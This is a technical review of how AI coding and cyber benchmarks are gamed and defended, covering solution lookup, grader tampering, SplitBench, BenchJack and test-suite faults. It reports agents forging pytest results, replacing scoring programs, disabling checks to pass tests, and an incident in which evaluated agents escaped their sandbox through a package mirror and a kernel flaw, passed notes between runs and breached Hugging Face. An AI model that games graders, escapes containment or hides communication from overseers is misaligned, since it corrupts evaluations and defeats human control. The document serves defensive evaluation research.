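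An allowlist is safer than a list of banned sites because agents can find the same code elsewhere, as they did when Poolside blocked GitHub. Poolside also needed GitHub to install dependencies and run the grader, which made blocking it awkward. Evaluators can often avoid this conflict by installing everything before the agent starts and restoring access only after the agent has finished. The package mirror has to be on the allowlist, so its contents need a cut-off date.

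Provider-side search is easy to miss because it runs on the developer's servers and does not pass through the sandbox's network. Adams and colleagues describe a command-line task in which GPT-5.4 had to extract the moves from a video of the game Zork. The model used its web search tool to look for the route on a site for speedrunners. A firewall around the sandbox cannot block such a search, so the evaluator has to turn the tool off in the harness.

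A planted marker could be a fake later commit whose message matches the issue and whose code contains a unique string. Listing all commits shows only the message, so the string appears in the transcript only if the agent opens what looks like the solution. The fake fix might mislead the agent or reveal that it is being tested, so markers are best used in separate runs that do not count towards the score. Markers also do not detect agents that look for the solution elsewhere.

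The evaluator can test the controls together by telling an agent to find the solution by any means and seeing whether it succeeds. This requires a sandbox that can contain an agent trying to break out.

### Choosing a sealed or realistic environment

After its own review, CAISI decided to run coding evaluations fully offline. For cyber evaluations, it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It had seen agents use the web legitimately in cyber tasks, for example to read documentation or consult a database of factored numbers.

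A sealed environment is better for historical bugs if the score is meant to show that an agent can solve new problems. A company that wants to know how an agent will perform with its usual tools has good reason to leave the web open, but it should then use newly written tasks. Open access is unrealistic for an old bug because the agent can copy the existing fix, which a developer facing a new bug cannot do.

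Some lookups are useful engineering. Adams and colleagues describe a task in which an agent found a small public graphics program that solved a similar problem and used it for inspiration. A sensible rule would allow this but forbid looking for the solution to the task itself.

Evaluators also need to publish what access they gave the agent. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly say whether to allow it. Two evaluators could therefore publish different scores for the same model on the same tasks, and readers would not know that only one agent could look up the answers.

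If the budget allows, an evaluator can run both old and newly written tasks in sealed and open environments. The new tasks have no public solution, so any drop in their scores in the sealed environment should come from losing legitimate help. If sealing lowers an agent's score by 14 points on old tasks and 2 on new ones, looking up solutions probably accounts for about 12 of the 14 points, provided that legitimate help is equally useful on both sets.

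## Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

An evaluator usually has to run a program to find out whether an agent has repaired it. This means the agent's code runs inside the test environment after the agent has stopped working. If that environment also produces the verdict, the code can change the verdict.

An agent can change its SWE-bench results by adding a file to the repository. Before running the tests, the benchmark's harness restores the test files that the original pull request changed, but it leaves any other file the agent has added. pytest, which runs the tests, automatically loads a settings file if the repository contains one. Code in that file can rewrite each test's reported result, so the log lists the hidden tests as passed even though the agent has neither seen nor altered them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used a short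 file of this kind to pass almost every task in the benchmark.

### Six ways to influence a verdict

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, sort the known attacks on graders into six classes:

- Disclosure of evaluation information: the agent obtains expected answers or hidden tests. The evaluation organisation METR saw a model retrieve an answer that the scoring program had already calculated and still held in memory.
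- Forged observations: the grader believes a report of success that the agent's code produced, as with the pytest settings file.
- Tampering with acceptance checks: the agent alters the tests, the scoring code or the tools they depend on. In another METR test, a model replaced the scoring program with one that accepts everything.
- Cross-case interference: one test changes the result of another. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, asks for a program that works in both Python and C. Its tests run the Python side first, which can replace the compiled C program before its turn comes.
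- Malicious evidence: the agent's output attacks the software that reads it. One draft grader reserved as much memory as a number in the output called for, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory.
- Access-policy misuse: the agent reaches places the task does not require, or uses a permitted service for something else. Agents at OpenAI turned a package mirror into a message board.

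Hiding the answers prevents only the first of these. Forging a test report, for example, requires no knowledge of the answers at all.

### Auditing a benchmark before agents run

Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley used past incidents to write a checklist of 30 yes-or-no items for benchmark builders. It covers isolation, the handling of agent output, model judges, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions and adversarial testing. Some items are simple rules, such as running the evaluation code outside the agent's container and never executing text that the agent supplies. One of the easiest is to run a "null agent", which submits an empty answer to every task. If it scores above zero on any task, the scoring logic has a gap.

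A person has to work through the checklist again for each new benchmark and each revision. The researchers therefore built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent through an audit in three stages:

1. Map the evaluation. The auditor finds the scoring code and the task files, lists every task and notes where anything the agent controls enters the grader.
2. Scan for flaws. It looks for eight classes of flaw with the help of ordinary code-analysis tools, and records the location, severity and affected tasks for each.
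3. Build and validate an exploit. It writes an attack, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point and improves it until the score stops rising. It may not edit the benchmark beforehand or use information that a model would not have in a normal run.

The third stage makes the audit much more convincing, because a score is much easier to verify than an AI model's list of suspected flaws.

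BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. It produced a working exploit for every benchmark and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. The exception was AgentBench, a varied collection of tasks, where the exploit scored below 90%. The ten working exploits are firmer evidence than the 219 flaws, many of which the tool flagged but did not exploit. The number of flaws in a benchmark is also a poor guide to their severity, because most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one benchmark-wide flaw is enough to make every score doubtful.

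These results show how high a score an agent could get without doing the work. They don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary runs, because BenchJack was told to look for exploits and could read the benchmark's code.

The same group had published an earlier, separate audit of eight benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the group's exploit agent scored 100% on five of them, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use. The benchmark counts from the two audits cannot be added together because the sets overlap. OSWorld is in both, and BenchJack later reached a near-perfect score on it, while GAIA is only in the earlier audit.

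Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the flaws. After one round, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when the researchers reran BenchJack on the patched benchmarks, it found new exploits, and only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. The researchers blame basic design choices that a patch to the code cannot undo, such as letting the agent and the grader share an environment.

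Repeated patching worked better on the four benchmarks with sounder designs: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-Bench Pro and WebArena (a web-browsing test). Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. The zeros mean only that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit.

### Moving the decision out of the test environment

SplitBench, a framework by Houlamy and colleagues, changes the design instead of patching it. It uses privilege separation, an old security principle that gives each part of a system only the access it needs. SplitBench is built on the assumption that the agent's code controls the whole environment in which the tests run, so a separate program, the Oracle, keeps the expected answers outside that environment and decides the verdict.

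One of the DeepSWE tasks shows how this works. The agent has to extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that a program can take every second letter of a piece of text. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]` should return "ace". In the original benchmark, a single test file contains the expression, the expected answer and the comparison, and all three are in the environment where the agent's code runs. SplitBench separates them:

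1. Capture. When the agent has finished, SplitBench copies the files it changed in the ABS repository. It leaves behind test files, compiled files and anything outside the repository.
2. Replay. It adds these files to a clean copy of the original environment and builds ABS there.
3. Run. A small program called the adapter receives `"abcdef"[::2]` and other expressions, without their answers, and runs them.
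4. Return the values. The adapter sends back what came out, in a fixed format and within a size limit.
5. Compare outside. The Oracle checks whether the returned value is "ace".

A forged message that all the tests passed does not help the agent, because the Oracle checks only values. The agent's code could take over the adapter and send any value, but it would have to send the right one for each of 109 inputs that it first receives during grading. The most direct way to do that is to implement the feature. The code also cannot leak the inputs, because the environment has no network access and SplitBench deletes the environment after each group of tests. A crash or a timeout counts as a failure.

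A separate container alone does not provide this protection. DeepSWE's original grader has its own container, but it applies the agent's patch there before running the tests, so any harmful file in the patch is in the container when the tests run.

SplitBench is useful only if it can grade existing tasks the same way their own graders do. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 converted 180 of 202 tasks (68 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 112 of the 113 in DeepSWE). Of the 22 failures, 14 were tasks that SplitBench does not support, such as those that require the agent to leave a service running or meet a speed target. The other eight failed for practical reasons, such as the task's size or a reference solution that did not pass its own tests.

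The median conversion cost about $10 at public prices, which is cheap compared with rebuilding a benchmark. But a second agent reviewed all 180 conversions and found something to correct in 173. In 67 of them, at least one problem affected security. An unreviewed automatic conversion would therefore be a poor basis for a score.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then ran both graders on the same files. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that did not compile, which affected only the original grader. In five, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In the last, the solution behaved differently from one run to the next. The comparison leaves out seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of an error in two conversions.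 Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the agreement rate only to 98.2%.

The agreement shows that SplitBench preserves the original standard, including its mistakes. It provides little evidence about whether SplitBench resists attack, because most of these attempts were presumably honest.

In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench still accepts the original test program's report for the regression tests, because converting thousands of them would have taken a lot of work. An agent cannot pass by forging that report alone, since the Oracle checks the values the new feature produces. But an agent that added the feature and broke something else could hide the damage by forging the report.

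### How the converted tasks stood up to attack

Houlamy and colleagues tried attacks designed for each task and accepted a conversion only if it rejected them. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks. SplitBench accepted none, but the acceptance rule guaranteed that result, so the 230 successes against the original graders are more informative.

In the main test, which came afterwards, Claude Opus 5.5 tried twice to pass each task without solving it. In the limited-knowledge attempt, it had the task and a description of SplitBench. In the full-knowledge attempt, it could also read the adapter and the Oracle's code, but not the hidden answers.

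| Outcome | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 180 | 180 |
| Stopped by the model's safeguards | 41 | 12 |
| Completed | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed without solving the task | 22 | 42 |
| Cause: weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Cause: answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Cause: faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Cause: error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
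| Cause: flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Weak tests account for 47 of the 64 passes. One task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, and its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. The attacker submitted every number below ten million. SplitBench keeps each task's own tests, so it has the same problem. The original graders also passed 40 of the 47 when they marked the same files. Another 12 passes relied entirely on answers that the attacker remembered or found online, and protecting the grader cannot prevent that.

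Two passes came from mistakes in the conversions. In a chess task, a comment in the Oracle's code revealed the winning moves, and the attacker with full knowledge read it. The other conversion never checked the server that the agent was supposed to set up. The reviewing agents had approved both conversions, although a careful human reader would probably have noticed either mistake.

The three faked implementations matter most for judging the design. In the first, the task was to add rolling statistics to a library, and the attacker's code passed the calculations to another library that already supported them. In the second, the code left a security hole open but took over the adapter's function and reported that the library had rejected the dangerous input. In the third, the code stopped the tests from running and wrote the adapter's report itself. It could write the report because the expected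 results, such as an error or a blocked call, could be worked out from the task description and the Oracle's code.

Houlamy and colleagues class these three as a limit on what SplitBench checks, not as a flaw in it. That distinction is fair, but the limit makes their claim that a compromised environment "cannot forge a pass" too strong. The protection depends on the answers being hard to guess, so it works well for 109 unfamiliar expressions but badly for a test whose only possible results are "accepted" and "rejected".

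The percentages are also less certain because they exclude the attempts that Claude's safeguards stopped, and the safeguards stopped many more attempts at the limited level. If all the stopped attempts had failed, SplitBench's rejection rates would have been 88% with limited knowledge and 77% with full knowledge. If they had all succeeded, the rates would have been 65% and 70%. The attacker probably benefited from reading the grading code, but the difference between 84% and 75% doesn't prove it.

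The safeguards also narrowed the attacks. To keep the safeguards from stopping the attacker, the researchers told it not to escape its container, gain extra privileges or attack SplitBench's network components. They themselves reviewed the network components' code and the container settings. No attempt passed by exploiting a flaw in SplitBench, which is encouraging, but this result covers only one attacker making one or two attempts per task within those limits.

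The same problem nearly invalidated a comparison with the original graders. The safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts, and the original graders passed 71 unsolved attempts among the remaining 96. The attempts that were stopped may have been very different from those that got through, so the 74% pass rate doesn't show how often the original graders can be fooled. A more useful test is to regrade the 71 successful attacks with SplitBench, which rejected 55 of them.

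### Repairing a separate verifier

A less drastic approach still runs the tests next to the agent's code, but in a separate container and with a grader hardened against attack. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) automates this for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Its software first moves the grader, which the paper calls the verifier, into its own sandbox and copies only the agent's expected output there. GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model that can see the verifier's code, then attacks the verifier. After each successful attack, the software repairs the verifier and the attacker tries again, for up to 15 rounds.

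The researchers tested the results with stronger models. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5, as shares of attempts:

| Verifier | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks without help | Attacks guided by published exploits | Attacks with the verifier's code in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

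Separating the grader from the agent stopped most published exploits from working, but an attacker who could read the verifier nearly always found another exploit. The second result matters for any public benchmark, since a model may have seen the grading code in training.

One task, a fix to the astronomy library astropy, shows why a single round of repairs is not enough. After separation, the agent could still submit its own tests in place of the real ones. The repair software restricted what the agent could submit, and the attacker then disabled a comparison function that the new tests relied on. When the software supplied its own function, the attacker overwrote that too. Opus 5 failed in all three attempts against the final version, but succeeded in all three against a version repaired only once, using a collection of earlier attacks.

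Every repair risks making the verifier reject correct solutions. Zeng and colleagues therefore accepted a repair only if known solutions still passed and a fresh agent could still solve the task. Without these checks and a review of each patch, the success rate of attacks with the code in view fell further, to 57.5%, but the honest pass rate also fell, to 71.2%. An evaluator who reports only the attack success rate would miss the drop in honest passes and mistake the result for an improvement.

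The 63% success rate here isn't directly comparable with the 25% that full-knowledge attackers achieved against SplitBench, because the attacking models, their instructions and the tasks all differed. Weak tests let an attack through SplitBench in 34 tasks, and 29 of those came from Terminal-Bench, which supplied only 68 of the 180 tasks. On Terminal-Bench alone, the attackers' success rate against SplitBench would probably be considerably higher than 25%. SplitBench still has the better design for tasks with unpredictable answers, because it produces its verdict somewhere the agent's code doesn't run.

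### Recording how the score came about

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) monitors the evaluation as it runs. It records what the agent could read and change, what reached the grader and where the score came from, then checks these events against a formal model of a sound evaluation. An agent might not exploit a weakness in a task, so BenchShield reports separately whether a weakness existed and whether the agent used it.

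The researchers also estimated how well ordinary isolation measures would have worked on 178 sets of task files, each with at least one recorded exploit. Running the grader in a separate environment was the most effective measure. It would have blocked the exploit in 82–95% of the affected tasks for four kinds of weakness: exposed secrets, control of the grader's files, undeclared files reaching the grader, and scores from an untrustworthy source. Blocking network access would have done so in only about 2%, because the exploits in this collection were mostly local. This is not evidence against using network controls to stop agents from looking up solutions.

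None of the measures helped with two other weaknesses, graders that count a crash as a pass and tests that accept work that does not fulfil the task's purpose. In one mathematical task, the grader ran in isolation and rebuilt the agent's proof from scratch. The agent's submission had switched off part of the proof checker, so the grader awarded full marks for an invalid proof. Isolation did not prevent this because the file reached the grader by the permitted route.

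In a test on 144 runs, BenchShield gave no verdict on 18 and classified 121 of the other 126 correctly (96%). Counting the 18 as errors lowers its accuracy to 84%. It never labelled a deliberate exploit as clean, but it flagged three honest runs as violations, so a person should check its flags before anyone publishes them.

A detector that saw only the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to missing evidence from the infrastructure. That probably explains part of it, since a transcript doesn't show which files reached the grader. But 36% is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, which suggests the detector was also poor.

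Evaluators could use BenchShield and SplitBench together. SplitBench prevents many attacks but can't show how the agent produced a correct value. A record of the run might reveal a faked implementation. However, Zheng and colleagues can recheck an old run without repeating it only if the evaluator collected the evidence at the time, which rules out most published results.

### Containing the evaluation itself

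All these designs assume that the agent can't get out of its sandbox, but in July 2026 models at OpenAI did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

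According to Houlamy and colleagues, who draw on OpenAI's technical report, the agents had permission to use a package mirror called Artifactory. They first used its shared credentials to build a message board for passing notes between runs. Later they exploited vulnerabilities in the mirror to get past the network controls. They also used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to act outside a container and take full control of the host machine.

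An allowlist would have approved the connection to Artifactory, so evaluators need to restrict what an agent can do on a permitted service as well as which services it can reach. A package mirror for an evaluation should be read-only, and each run should have its own credentials. SplitBench partly does this by passing requests to the model's developer through a relay that adds the password, so the agent never has a password it could use elsewhere. Its network proxy still can't distinguish a legitimate request to an approved site from a harmful one, which its designers list as unfinished work.

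The kernel flaw is a reason for stronger isolation. Containers on one machine share its kernel, so one unpatched bug can defeat all of them. A virtual machine gives each run its own kernel, which makes escape harder, although agents have found bugs in virtual machines too. Stronger isolation would not have stopped the forged pytest report, which used only access that the benchmark grants, so evaluators need to secure both the sandbox and the route from the agent's work to the grader.

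Containment can also fail without any clever attack, as when Anthropic unintentionally connected Claude to the open internet in the incidents described earlier. Improving the sandbox software doesn't help if someone configures it wrongly. The simplest safeguard is a script that runs inside the environment before the agent starts. It should try to reach an outside address, another run and the host machine, and cancel the evaluation if it reaches any of them. The script has to run again whenever the configuration changes.

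Evaluators should also decide in advance what would make them stop an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

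The people on call had to decide whether an ambiguous warning justified interrupting the evaluation. A written rule would have made the decision easier. For example, any communication between runs that are supposed to be isolated could automatically pause all of them until someone outside the evaluation team has reviewed it. Some pauses would be unnecessary, but that is a minor drawback when the agents are skilled at hacking and their safeguards are off.

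The same reasoning applies to the review after an incident. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse only what happened between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the alert on 27 June and the decision to continue. An independent review should start with the first warning, which is possible only if the evaluator has kept logs from before anyone knew there was a problem.

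## Tests that pass wrong code or reject right code

Even a tamper-proof grader gives wrong verdicts if its tests are poor, as happened with the weak tests in 34 SplitBench tasks. Over-strict tests fail correct solutions, which lowers the test suite's sensitivity, while weak tests pass wrong solutions, which lowers its specificity. Benchmarks built from old pull requests are prone to both faults because the original developers wrote the tests to confirm their own fix and had no reason to make them fair to other fixes.

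### Four kinds of faulty task

An over-strict test can reject a patch before checking what it does. In pylint-4551, a user asked for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the user never mentioned. If an agent's patch handles type hints correctly but has no function of that name, the import fails and the tests in that file never run.

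Other tests check for work that the task description doesn't request. The issue for sympy-18199 requests one fix, but the tests check for three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Low-coverage tests can pass wrong code. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an audit of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, describes a task from the forum software NodeBB. The agent has to let people register with an invitation but no email address. Both of the task's tests still supply an email address, so a patch that leaves out this part of the feature can pass.

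Finally, a misleading prompt points the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the prompt describes a function as receiving one type of object, but the test passes it another. Tests can also be wrong. The LessWrong audit found one that requires the operator "is not one of" to return false for a number that is not on the list. The original developers later corrected this mistake, but the benchmark uses their earlier tests, which reject a correct implementation of the operator and accept one that repeats the bug.

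### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). Of these, 49 had tests that were too strict, 26 had tests that checked for unstated requirements, and seven had other problems.

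The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. The 82 known faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks in this audit. The selection also made weak tests hard to find, because a weak test usually produces a pass and OpenAI was reviewing tasks that o3 often failed.

The audit of SWE-Bench Pro began with an automated filter, which used the assignments, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. Investigator agents examined each task several times, with access to its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task.

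The reviewing agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises these results as about 30%. The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. This is only moderate agreement, because the engineers often chose several categories for one task, which makes an overlap more likely. The engineers could also read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, so the two reviews were not fully independent.

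The engineers and the agent review disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers most often chose low coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent review.

### The tasks nobody flagged

Both SWE-Bench Pro percentages count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound. OpenAI's reviews show how many of the filter's warnings were justified, but not how many broken tasks the filter missed. An evaluator can estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks the same way. If five of 50 sampled tasks were broken, about 45 of the 445 probably would be.

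Two later projects looked at every task. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) searched both benchmarks for tests that require something the assignment doesn't specify. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each assignment and its tests, then tried to describe a reasonable, correct fix that would fail. A task counted as faulty only if both models thought such a fix existed. On 206 tasks already known to be faulty or fair, this method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Those tasks were clear cases, so the method is probably less accurate on borderline ones.

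Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, combined automated audits with 404 hours of work by 23 engineers. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

| Review | Benchmark | Tasks examined | Tasks found faulty | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, engineers | SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 82 | 16.4% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | SWE-Bench Pro | 286 | 200 | 27.4% |
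| OpenAI, engineers | SWE-Bench Pro | 286 | 249 | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 117 | 23.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 258 | 35.3% |
| Dan and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 480 | 65.7% |

The last figure uses a much broader definition of a fault. In 223 of the 480 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the files that run the tests or read their results. Some of those changes mattered, because a script that runs a whole repository's tests can exhaust the machine's memory and cause a correct patch to fail. Excluding the grading, environment and miscellaneous categories leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two lists may not contain the same tasks.

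### Why 30% broken does not mean a 70% ceiling

A model can score above 70% even if 30% of tasks are broken. The best model had already scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro when OpenAI published its audit.

Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy. The engineers judged 34.1% of tasks to be broken, but the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was low test coverage. That leaves about 25% that are likely to reject correct code. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 75%, or about 77% using the agent review's figures. The best score is higher than both, so the model must also have passed some of the unfair tasks.

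Agents can still solve some tasks whose tests are unfair. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the tasks with over-strict tests, compared with 88% of the others. An agent may guess the expected function name or infer it from the surrounding code. It may also remember the reference solution or look it up, and a copy of that solution passes even the strictest test. Dan and colleagues report that one model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks.

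An evaluator can't find the highest possible score by subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100%, because some broken tasks pass wrong work. Each broken task needs a label showing whether it tends to fail correct work or pass wrong work.

### Wrong patches that passed

Someone who reads a test can easily overlook what it fails to check. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for these gaps by writing new tests and running them. They used 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. For each task, their software followed four steps:

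1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests. It then rewrites any that depend on incidental details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. The software traces which lines of code affect the fix or depend on it, and GPT-5 writes tests for lines that no test has run.
3. GPT-5 writes mutants, which are patches that pass the tests but contain a subtle mistake. Three model votes filter out irrelevant mutants and identify those that behave like the gold patch.
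4. For each wrong mutant that still passes, GPT-5 adds a test that the mutant fails and the gold patch passes. It also loosens tests that reject mutants equivalent to the gold patch.

One astropy task requires a file reader to accept "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. A mutant that accepted only "NO" and "no" passed because the original tests used no other capitalisation.

The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8% of those that had passed. The 30 agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

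All 30 agents changed position, but their original scores lay between 70.4% and 78.8%, so a small change could reorder them. An earlier method, UTBoost, lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average and still changed 24 positions. The correlation between the old and new rankings in *SWE-ABS* was 0.82, so the strongest agents mostly stayed near the top.

Some of the rejected patches were clearly wrong. One Django issue concerned the "Save as new" button, which creates a new record. Users should see it if they have permission to add records, but an agent's patch required permission to change existing records as well. The original tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them.

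Yu and colleagues also tested 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In 97 of them (64.7%), at least one accepted patch failed the new tests. OpenAI's reviewers had named low coverage as the main fault in less than 10% of the benchmark. The two measures differ because *SWE-ABS* counts a task even if its tests miss only one corner case. Even so, the gap suggests that reviewers miss many weak tests when they have no wrong patches to run.

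### When stronger tests become too strict

New tests can also reject correct solutions, especially when the model writing them can see the gold patch. In pytest-7205, pytest crashed when it displayed certain binary values. The gold patch displays them safely and shortens the text to 42 characters. One of the new tests required the output to be at most 42 characters, although the issue sets no such limit. The step meant to remove such details failed to remove this one.

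Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found tests tied to the gold patch in 53 of them, which they revised or removed. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 10.6% is the share of tasks with such tests, not the share of valid patches that the tests rejected. That second share could be higher or lower.

Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original 11,041. These tasks make up 10.6% of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejections, even after their correction. Some of their tests may still be too strict, so a range of 15–20% is a safer summary than the published 19.8%.

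Programmers could also reasonably disagree about whether the 25 failing patches in the paper's opening example are wrong. The task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The patches failed a new test because they did not convert its numeric password to text, but the paper's summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords.

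*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in tests written by coding agents, using 82,579 patches from 619 tasks. The tests from GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches, the highest rate in the study, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Those from Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones. An evaluator who measured only how many wrong patches the tests rejected would rank GPT-5.6 Sol first and miss that its tests also rejected about half of the correct patches.

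The labels in this study come from the benchmarks' official tests, so some apparent errors may be errors in the labels. In a task from the web server Caddy, a generated test accepted a patch labelled wrong because the test ignored the order of some addresses. The official tests check the order, but the issue does not specify one. Lu and colleagues tried to remove tasks with poor official tests before the experiment, which limits this problem but does not eliminate it.

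### Agents that exploited a weak check

Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and judged that 82 had faulty logic or were incomplete fixes. Most of these look like ordinary mistakes. CAISI looked for agents that passed a check while plainly missing the purpose of the task, and found cases in two benchmarks.

In CVE-Bench, an agent must use a known software vulnerability to cause a specific effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. The grader checks only for the effect. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formed request that trapped the server in an endless loop. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data, without using the vulnerability. CAISI found similar bypasses by Claude Opus 4, o1, o3 and o4-mini in its 15-task version. Several models exploited the same few tasks, so repairing those would remove much of the problem.

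CAISI found that o4-mini had fitted its patch to the tests in five of its passes on SWE-bench Verified, out of 498 tasks. In one, an internal check in the code failed when some keys and values overlapped. The fix proposed in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check. CAISI found no such passes by the other four models in its transcript review.

The o4-mini cases amount to 1% of its tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues rejected about a fifth of accepted patches. The agents and methods differed, but the gap suggests that careless work causes many more false passes than obvious exploitation of the tests. An evaluator who only searches transcripts for cheating will therefore miss most false passes.

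Checks that are hard to pass by accident offer better protection. In CAISI's analysis, all 14 models tried to guess the secret string on at least one of Cybench's hacking challenges, and none succeeded.

### Calibrating a test suite

To measure both error rates, an evaluator needs patches whose correctness someone has established without relying on the tests. The procedure has five checks:

1. The gold patch must pass in the harness that the evaluator will use. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that 23 of 50 SWE-bench tasks failed this check, mostly because of faults in the evaluators' own software. For nine tasks, it used the wrong program to run the tests.
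2. An empty patch must fail. Dan and colleagues confirmed this and the previous check on all 642 tasks in their revised benchmark.
3. Varied correct solutions must pass. One way to obtain them is to ask programmers who have seen neither the tests nor the gold patch to solve the task. Another is to have experts look for correct patches among those that failed.
4. Plausible wrong solutions must fail. Useful examples include mutants, patches that handle only the case quoted in the issue, and patches that disable an inconvenient check, as o4-mini's did.
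5. Repeated runs of the same patch must agree. Each run should start in a fresh container, so that files left by the previous one cannot affect it.

The faulty "is not one of" test passes the first two checks because the gold patch contains the same bug. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a case that only the third check would catch. A program's help text left out an option, and a model added the option and confirmed that it appeared. The patch still failed the test, because the test required the function to return the help text and the patched function still printed it.

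Repeated runs can expose faults unrelated to the patch. On some tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the test runner started up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file and crashed without running anything. For 16 other tasks, the list of required tests included a whole file, so one unreliable test in that file could cause a correct patch to fail.

Estimates of a test suite's sensitivity and specificity depend on which patches the evaluator chooses. Almost any suite would look good against absurdly bad patches, so the wrong patches should resemble real attempts by agents about as capable as those under test.

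A few patches per task can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. If a test wrongly rejects 10% of correct solutions, 20 correct solutions chosen at random still have a 12% chance of all passing. The evaluator should also set some patches aside before changing any tests, because rewriting a suite to reject one mutant is no evidence that it will reject others.

### Repairing a faulty task

When a test requires something the assignment leaves out, the evaluator can either add it to the assignment or relax the test. Dan and colleagues changed the assignment, then required a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the gold patch, to solve the task from the new text and pass the hidden tests. If the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task.

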